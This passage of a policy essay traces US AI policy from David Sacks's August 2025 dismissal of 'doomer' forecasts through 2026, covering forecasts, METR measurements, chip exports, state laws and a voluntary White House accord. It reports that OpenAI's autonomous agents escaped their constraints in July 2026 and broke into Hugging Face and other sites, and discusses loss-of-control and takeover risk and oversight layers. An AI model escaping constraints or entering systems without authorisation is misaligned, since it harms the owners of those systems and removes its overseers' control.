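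- Companies kept overtaking one another with each release, which he said "shouldn't be possible" once one of them had achieved a rapid take-off.
- Models were specialising in coding, mathematics or a particular personality, and no single model was becoming best at everything.

Sacks called this situation "Goldilocks", with five American companies competing at the frontier and open models offering 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between many combinations of people and AI. Sacks thought predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself" because people still had to give the models their goals and check their work. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, contrasted this view with a survey in which layoffs jumped by 140% in July, with almost half connected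 to AI and other "technological updates". One month of layoffs is weak evidence either way, and unemployment is a different danger from the ones at issue here.

Sacks most feared an alliance of government and large companies that would use AI for censorship, and he thought competition made that harder. He also wrote that the AI race was "highly dynamic so this could change", a qualification missing from Krishnan's statement.

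Cowen agreed with Sacks and found the replies to him "rather unconvincing". He was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it did not indicate that the extreme scenarios, destructive or utopian, were correct, "quite the contrary". An incremental product is no evidence that a take-off is coming, but whether it is evidence against one, as Cowen suggests, depends on when people expected the take-off.

### What the forecasters had predicted

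Sacks's evidence supports the conclusion that there had been no take-off by August 2025, because a take-off would probably have put one company far ahead, and none was. It would show that the forecasts were wrong only if forecasters had expected a take-off by then.

The best-known forecasts from company leaders and from the scenario *AI 2027* had later dates:

| Forecaster | Forecast | When it would fall due |
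| --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027* | AI improves itself rapidly and escapes control | 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Powerful AI" could arrive | 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI arrives during Trump's presidency | January 2029 |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | AGI arrives within three to five years of April 2025 | 2028 to 2030 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months of March 2025 | September 2025 |

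Fortune (2025) reported Schmidt's forecast and Amodei's forecast of powerful AI, and Heikkilä and colleagues reported Altman's. Vance had said in a May interview that he had read *AI 2027*, so the scenario was known in the White House. Its chapter on mid-2025 is called "Stumbling Agents", which describes users' complaints fairly well.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter under his first name, made this point in a reply to Krishnan and Gary Marcus. Marcus, a psychologist, had just argued in the New York Times that the fever dream of imminent superintelligence was breaking. Zvi (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, wrote that "approximately zero people" had thought AGI more likely than not by the end of 2025. He compared claims like Marcus's to telling someone in 1911 that his 1906 warning of a great-power war had been a fever dream because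 no war had come yet.

The lack of a rapid take-off by August 2025 should have changed most forecasts only slightly. Suppose a forecaster had given a 50% chance of a rapid take-off by 2030, including a 3% chance that it would happen before August 2025. When it had not happened by then, she should have lowered her estimate to about 48% (0.47 divided by 0.97). Someone who had put most of her probability on early 2025 would have had to lower it much more, but such forecasters are hard to find.

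One forecast in the table, Amodei's figure for how much code AI would write, did fail. Zvi estimated in September that AI was generating about 40% of all code, and a quarter or less of the code that went into production. He had bet against Amodei's figure at the time, and said people should now put less weight on Anthropic's projections. But Amodei's mistake was largely about how fast companies would adopt AI, so it is weak evidence of whether a more capable system would be dangerous.

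Sacks's side can fairly complain that forecasters can keep moving the date so that nothing ever counts against them. Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved its expected date for AGI from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptical essay. Its author accepts one reasonable adjustment but thinks repeated ones should make people re-examine their basic assumptions. Zvi partly agrees with the complaint. He wrote in *AI #194* in November 2026 that forecasters should lose some credibility if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, but only some, because half of events will happen after even a well-calibrated forecaster's median date.

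Krishnan's claim also depends on what "imminent" means. Zvi thought the claim was reasonable if Krishnan meant within six months or perhaps a year. Governments need longer than that to write rules, build testing institutes and agree on anything with China, so a policymaker also has to care about AGI in five or ten years. Even Marcus put AGI only eight to fifteen years away. By early September, the only reason Zvi had heard Krishnan give for the claim was GPT-5, and Krishnan had promised to write about the subject separately.

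### The dangers that need no take-off

Sacks wrote about "Doomer narratives" as if they all depended on a rapid take-off by one company. Some did, and close competition is evidence against those. But a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous even if four other companies have models just as good. The risk may even be greater, because all five companies then have to keep their safeguards working. The open models that Sacks welcomed make this harder, since anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards.

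He had reason to know this, because the Action Plan he co-wrote recommended testing frontier models for these risks. He did not disown that recommendation in August. In practice, he was rejecting one scenario while his government kept preparing for others.

Loss of control does not require a single leader either. Several companies could each build systems they don't understand, and competition might give them less time to check them. Competition could also help, since one company's model might catch or contain another's. Sacks could have developed that argument from Srinivasan's idea of a balance of power, but it only works if people can control the models doing the containing.

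### What the measurements showed

Others in Washington went further than Sacks and treated GPT-5 as a failure. Dave Kasten, who follows AI policy there, reported that "tons of people who barely use AI" were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. Zvi quoted him in *GPT-5* and called the release a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment", meaning that people had overreacted to a good Chinese model in January and were underrating a good American one in August.

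GPT-5's name contributed to its muted reception, because OpenAI had taught people to expect a much bigger model with each new number but had built GPT-5 as a refinement, partly to keep running costs down. OpenAI had also released several strong models since GPT-4, so users had received most of the improvement gradually. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published the day after the release, argued that the reception was misleading. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, said that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that people who saw a slowdown were "fooling themselves".

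METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress more systematically. It estimates how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* said that GPT-5 "perfectly fits" the exponential trend on this measure, and warned that people like Sacks might now have "a false sense of security".

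Later models kept up with the trend. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320. METR then corrected its method, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. But by May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over four times its January figure for GPT-5. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring longer time horizons than that.

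METR itself reported in August 2025 that coding agents often wrote programs that worked but that nobody could use without further changes, so the automatic scoring behind these figures may exaggerate how useful the agents are. This is a reason to doubt that a model with a 16-hour horizon can replace two days of an engineer's work. It doesn't account for the growth in the figures unless the gap between test scores and usefulness was widening just as fast.

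The record of expert forecasts is also evidence against Krishnan. When two officials announced that forecasts had overestimated the pace of AI progress, some of the most careful ones had already proved too slow. In a 2022 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025, a few weeks before GPT-5's release. Both groups also underestimated progress on three standard benchmarks.

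Sacks's own observations have held up better than Krishnan's claim. Zvi disputed that all the models were equally good, but agreed in 2025 that the competition was "closer than one would have expected". No company had pulled far ahead by November 2026, when Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's latest model matched Anthropic's on one index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another.

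But that same month a METR report on how far AI was speeding up AI research led many forecasters to expect dramatic change sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, now took an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline. Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety at the US AI Safety Institute, spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". They may turn out to be wrong, and Zvi himself thought people had changed their estimates too much. Still, many well-informed people were more worried, although the leading models were about as close together as in 2025. The closeness of the models is very little evidence of how fast they are all improving.

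### Chip sales to China

A forecast of take-off ought to affect decisions on chip exports more than any other decision in 2025. If AGI is two years away, every advanced chip China gets now might matter. If it is fifteen years away, today's chips will be obsolete by then, and a ban may mainly push China to build a better chip industry of its own.

Heikkilä and colleagues wrote that suspicions of a slowdown were "already starting to feed into US trade and tech policy", and cited Sacks's post as a signal. Soon after the post, Trump struck a deal with Nvidia to restart sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market, and said he might allow a reduced version of its more powerful Blackwell chips. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute told them that Washington's new enthusiasm for spreading American AI abroad was "likely due to a different belief" about a sudden take-off.

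The dates don't fit well with the claim that GPT-5 led to the chip sales. The administration had blocked H20 sales in April, but Nvidia announced in mid-July that Washington had promised to license them again, more than three weeks before GPT-5 came out. In August, the government added the condition that it receive 15% of the revenue. Zvi replied to the Financial Times that the administration had also agreed to a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates months earlier, and that "Causation doesn't run backwards in time." He regarded GPT-5 as the latest talking point for people who had already decided to pursue market share.

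The 15% share is hard to explain by any view about AGI. According to Transformer, White House technology staff had not vetted the arrangement, though a careful reassessment of AI forecasts would presumably have involved them. Transformer also reported that some officials were considering resigning over it. Members of Congress from both parties objected.

In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for a 25% share of the revenue. GPT-5's reception could have made that decision easier, but Trump had already shown in July and August that he was willing to allow chip sales.

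McBride may still be right that belief played a part in the July decision, even if GPT-5 did not. In May 2025, Sacks said on his podcast that it was legitimate to worry about superintelligence growing beyond human control, but that people were hyping the danger "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article on a partisan site, quotes the remark. Sacks therefore held a version of this view before the decision, and it would have made selling chips seem less risky. He also wanted the world to build on American chips, which was reason enough to sell them.

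### State laws and the arguments Sacks used later

Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws did not visibly rely on the failed forecasts. In October, Sacks had accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and endangering start-ups. By then he was attacking the motives of those who warned about AI, which did not depend on whether the forecasts had failed.

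In 2026 Sacks relied mostly on the argument that the US had to compete with China. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reported that he had built Trump's AI agenda on the premise that China, not catastrophic risk, was the overriding threat. When the White House considered a 90-day review of new frontier models that spring, Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was an eternity in AI and that China would race ahead. In June, as the government restricted access to some advanced models, he wrote that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Unlike the August 2025 claim, the argument about China did not weaken each time a company released a more capable model.

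### Has Sacks changed his mind?

Sacks left his White House post in spring 2026 but stayed on as co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers. That September, as AI executives called for a slowdown, he told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", which politicians had an incentive to amplify before an election. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* also quotes him as saying that "these risks can be managed" and telling Amodei, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He still thought the people warning about AI were exaggerating, but calling the risks manageable is different from saying those people were wrong.

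He had also begun to speak of superintelligence as something governments would soon have. In November, he predicted that Democrats would use AI legislation to build a censorship regime far more powerful than anything during the Covid pandemic, "because we're talking about superintelligence here", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). He had long held this fear about the state and large companies, but fifteen months earlier he had called the technology overhyped.

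By 1 December, Sacks was taking seriously something close to loss of control, an outcome he had once counted among doomer narratives. His "biggest worry" was that a company would train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which he called "a recipe for Frankenstein". In August 2025, he had reassured readers that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. He presented the new worry as a criticism of how Anthropic trains Claude rather than a correction of his earlier post. Many safety researchers fear that a system could come to resist instructions without anyone intending it, whereas Sacks was blaming a deliberate choice.

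The claim that the forecasts had failed came too late to affect the revocation of Biden's order, the Paris summit or the first decision to resume H20 sales. It probably helped officials defend policies they had already chosen, and may have made it easier to loosen chip export controls further. The doubts behind it predated GPT-5 and may have influenced Sacks's advice from the start, but he also had commercial and political reasons to give it.

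## How the policy changed after the incidents of 2026

In August 2025, David Sacks declared the doomer narratives wrong but added that the situation could change. The events of 2026 provide a test of how much such beliefs had shaped American AI policy. Officials who had relaxed the policy because they thought the danger was small would be expected to tighten it again after strong evidence of danger, while officials with other reasons could take the danger more seriously and still change little.

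### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the fourth summit in the series, now called the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration's signatories called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of trust and economic benefit but made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. Its closest equivalent is a remark that "potential security aspects remain important", followed by voluntary measures and shared guidance.

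Bologa counts 91 endorsing countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. The text required so little that it was easy to sign, so a signature is poor evidence of what a government believed. Britain, for example, signed while AISI was measuring how quickly AI was getting better at hacking.

The United States signed the Delhi declaration after declining to sign the one in Paris, where the Trump administration had reportedly disliked the language on multilateralism and inclusivity. The Delhi declaration used similar language. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists "democratising AI resources" and social empowerment among its seven pillars. Relations with India may have mattered more this time. The two countries signed a separate declaration on AI at the summit, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Michael Kratsios,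 Trump's science adviser, was also promoting American technology. He urged other countries to use it to build "sovereign" AI, as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports.

Kratsios told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". But the Brookings Institution notes that he also called regulatory and other frameworks for AI a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national one. He objected to other countries writing the rules, and that objection did not depend on how dangerous he thought AI was.

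Little remained of the plans made in Seoul. TIME described the Delhi summit as partly a trade fair and found that the "frontier AI commitments" released there made no overt mention of the earlier summits' efforts at coordination.

### A Republican bill in Utah

That same month the White House helped stop a Utah AI safety bill written by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill covered only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

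On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The bill does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican primary voters, who in June chose him over a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%.

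The objection that best fits this bill is that states should not write rules for AI developers, which was also the point of Trump's December 2025 order. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump's usual complaints about AI rules fit the bill badly, because Democrats had not written it, its main duties had nothing to do with bias or speech, and it spared the start-ups that JD Vance had said such rules would crush.

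### The new evidence

Most of the new evidence in 2026 concerned hacking. By February, AISI had found that AI's hacking abilities were growing faster, and by May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the limit of METR's tests.

In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), interpreted the order as a reaction to the models' cyber abilities. Sacks and industry leaders had objected to a 90-day review that spring, so the order went partly against their wishes, but it let companies refuse the examination.

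In July, autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents also broke into other websites, including an Australian government portal, and other companies then reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused some of its training in August and training of its latest models in September.

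These incidents undermined two of the sceptics' arguments, because OpenAI for a time did not control agents that it owned. Anne Bouverot had kept loss of control out of the Paris summit because there was "no evidence" of it, and Marc Andreessen had argued that AI is code that people own and control. The incidents were not catastrophes, though, and a sceptic could reasonably say that the companies had regained control.

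### "Morally binding"

In his first public response, in September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and, according to Axios, said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. This was the plainest version of the claim that AI's risks are overstated, which he had not made when he revoked Biden's order. He also argued that a slowdown could help Chinese firms and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misused AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The law enforcement argument does not address the July breach, which began when the agents slipped their constraints, not when a criminal misused them.

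Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on an AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

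- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

The first layer clearly responds to the incidents of summer 2026. Alignment means, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said almost nothing about models escaping control. By September 2026, Trump was asking companies to guard against a mild form of this.

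But nobody can enforce the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies agreed only that turning its terms into law might make sense over time. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

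Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, before his executive order. None of the accord's four layers includes the promise companies made in Seoul to hold back a model they could not make safe enough. Federal policy towards developers in late 2026 was therefore roughly the same as in the summer of 2023, when AI was much weaker.

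Voluntary restraint also has a legal problem. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Sacks told technology leaders who wanted to slow down to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A company can slow down alone, but companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A law requiring precautions from every company would reduce the need for such agreements.

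### The new name for AI

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The new term usually means AI more capable than AGI, yet a year earlier his adviser Sriram Krishnan had called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump was inaugurating an "Era of Super Intelligence". According to Crowell & Moring, the new term was meant to capture the technology's promise and rapidly growing capabilities, not to serve as a warning. In a poll the firm cites, 53% preferred the old term and 9% preferred the new one.

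The US institute for testing AI also got its third name in three years. It was first the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The law firm expects Congress to ask how the institute's mission, staff and independence have changed.

### Talking to China

Trump rejected international rules, but he was willing to discuss AI with China. When he and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed on the term "super intelligence".

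Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese state media outlet Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

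This was a significant change in what the American government would discuss, since Vance had not mentioned loss of control in Paris. But neither country can easily check whether a human is in charge of the other's weapons, and the word "major" excludes smaller operations.

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that day, "We have to be careful" with AI. He called it "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed managing. He then said he opposed any form of "globalist regulation". Two months earlier he had dismissed the most extreme warning about AI as a hoax. He now acknowledged that AI posed some danger, though not necessarily the one described in that warning.

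Meanwhile, the two governments were quarrelling over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. The administration had earlier been much more permissive, approving the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May, although none had shipped by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress was demanding stricter controls after reports of suspected Chinese espionage around Nvidia. The chip rule was binding, but it restricted China's access to computing power and imposed no requirements on American developers' models.

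### Jay Clayton and the "risk of not being first"

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in technology. The force's other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office and is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The force had 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

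Clayton called superintelligence a national security issue and did not call the warnings exaggerated, but he rejected a pause because other countries would carry on. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would better enable the United States to deal with AI's dangers, including unidentified ones.

That argument may work for dangers from adversaries, but it works less well for accidents like the July breach, because a country that hurries to be first has less time to find out how its own systems misbehave. Being first would help if the leader then used its advantage to slow down and check, but Clayton did not promise that.

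He compared AI to aviation, where he said the government had promoted both the industry and safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. American regulators must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, so the comparison supports much stricter rules than Trump had proposed for AI. Clayton thought existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could address AI's harms. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it mostly applies after the damage is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

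### What the states required

States imposed the binding duties. California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then signed a lighter bill by the same author, Scott Wiener, in 2025. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and WilmerHale notes that New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Illinois also requires safety audits, so a company that had voluntarily promised Trump audits could now be legally required to undergo them. In October 2026, California added laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

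Crowell & Moring says that the cyber breaches raised concern about AI safety and helped prompt the wave of state laws. California's 2025 law came before the breaches, so they cannot explain it, but they may have helped prompt later ones. Newsom had already acknowledged the danger when he vetoed SB 1047, so California's law is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

Colorado's legislators repealed and replaced the state's law on algorithmic bias, the only state law Trump had named in his December 2025 order. Governments had combined the agendas on severe risk and bias in 2023, but the two were now separating in the states as well. More states were adopting laws on severe risk, even as Colorado repealed the best-known law on bias.

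### The midterms and the new Congress

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites one exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. The question covered AI and data centres together, and WilmerHale lists jobs, electricity bills and children's safety as the concerns candidates campaigned on. Voters had made AI politically important, but they did not necessarily fear a catastrophe.

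Ted Cruz, who had led the failed attempt at a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, said in November that he hoped the two parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. This was a striking change of language from April 2025, when he had put "safety" in scare quotes, though the remark carried little political risk because he was about to lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

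The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. They must have written most of it before that month's breach. It would go further than either Biden's order or the accord:

| | Biden's order (2023) | White House accord (2026) | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Companies that sign | Developers of models above 10^26 operations |
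| What they report | Training plans and test results, to the government | Findings on controls, to the company's own board | Safety incidents, to the government |
| Outside audit | Not required | Promised | Required |
| Government power to halt a model | None | None | Yes, in case of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Legal force | Binding until January 2025 | None | Binding if passed |

Under the last power, the Commerce Secretary could suspend even a company's internal use of a model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from inside an AI developer, so a rule covering only public releases would not have applied to them.

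The bill's sponsors disagreed about how far it should override state law. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, which would have blocked bills like Fiefia's. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve stricter state laws. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of the month, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

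In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further, proposing to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. By the beginning of December, Congress had passed none of these bills. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all vote. The Democrats will therefore need dozens of Republicans in the House and at least 11 in the Senate to enact any bill that Trump vetoes. Britain's Labour government, which has no such obstacle, had not introduced its promised bill either.

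### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The organisers' two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Their motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and they have appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the CERN physics laboratory, as Swiss delegate, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*.

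Safety is back on the summit agenda alongside prosperity, much as it was in Seoul. Swiss minister Albert Rosti spoke of establishing stable processes for international dialogue. That is less ambitious than the risk thresholds ministers planned in 2024, and American opposition to "globalist regulation" makes anything more ambitious unlikely.

### Did the evidence change minds?

Officials appear to have learned something in 2026. Trump set up voluntary checks on new models as their hacking abilities grew. After AI agents broke into other companies' systems, he signed a document on preventing such break-ins. He and Xi discussed keeping AI under human control. Cruz began to describe catastrophic risk as a problem for both parties.

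The same record also suggests that the motives behind the 2025 shift still limited how far the policy changed. The White House opposed a Republican's safety bill that would have applied to the largest developers, and it asked American companies only for promises. The approaching election gave Trump another reason to be seen acting, whatever he believed.

Both accounts can be true, since evidence may change what officials are willing to say before it changes what they require. Governments can also be slow to act. Biden signed his order eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, and by early December 2026 less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face breach. Trump may also have remained unconvinced, and that could still have been holding back stricter rules.

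Clayton's position is the best evidence that officials could oppose new restrictions on AI without disbelieving in its risks. He accepted that there were known and unknown risks, but he rejected a pause and preferred existing law because he thought the United States had to stay ahead of China. Stronger evidence of danger changed how Washington talked about AI and led to some voluntary checks, but rivalry with China and opposition to regulation still determined how far the government would go.
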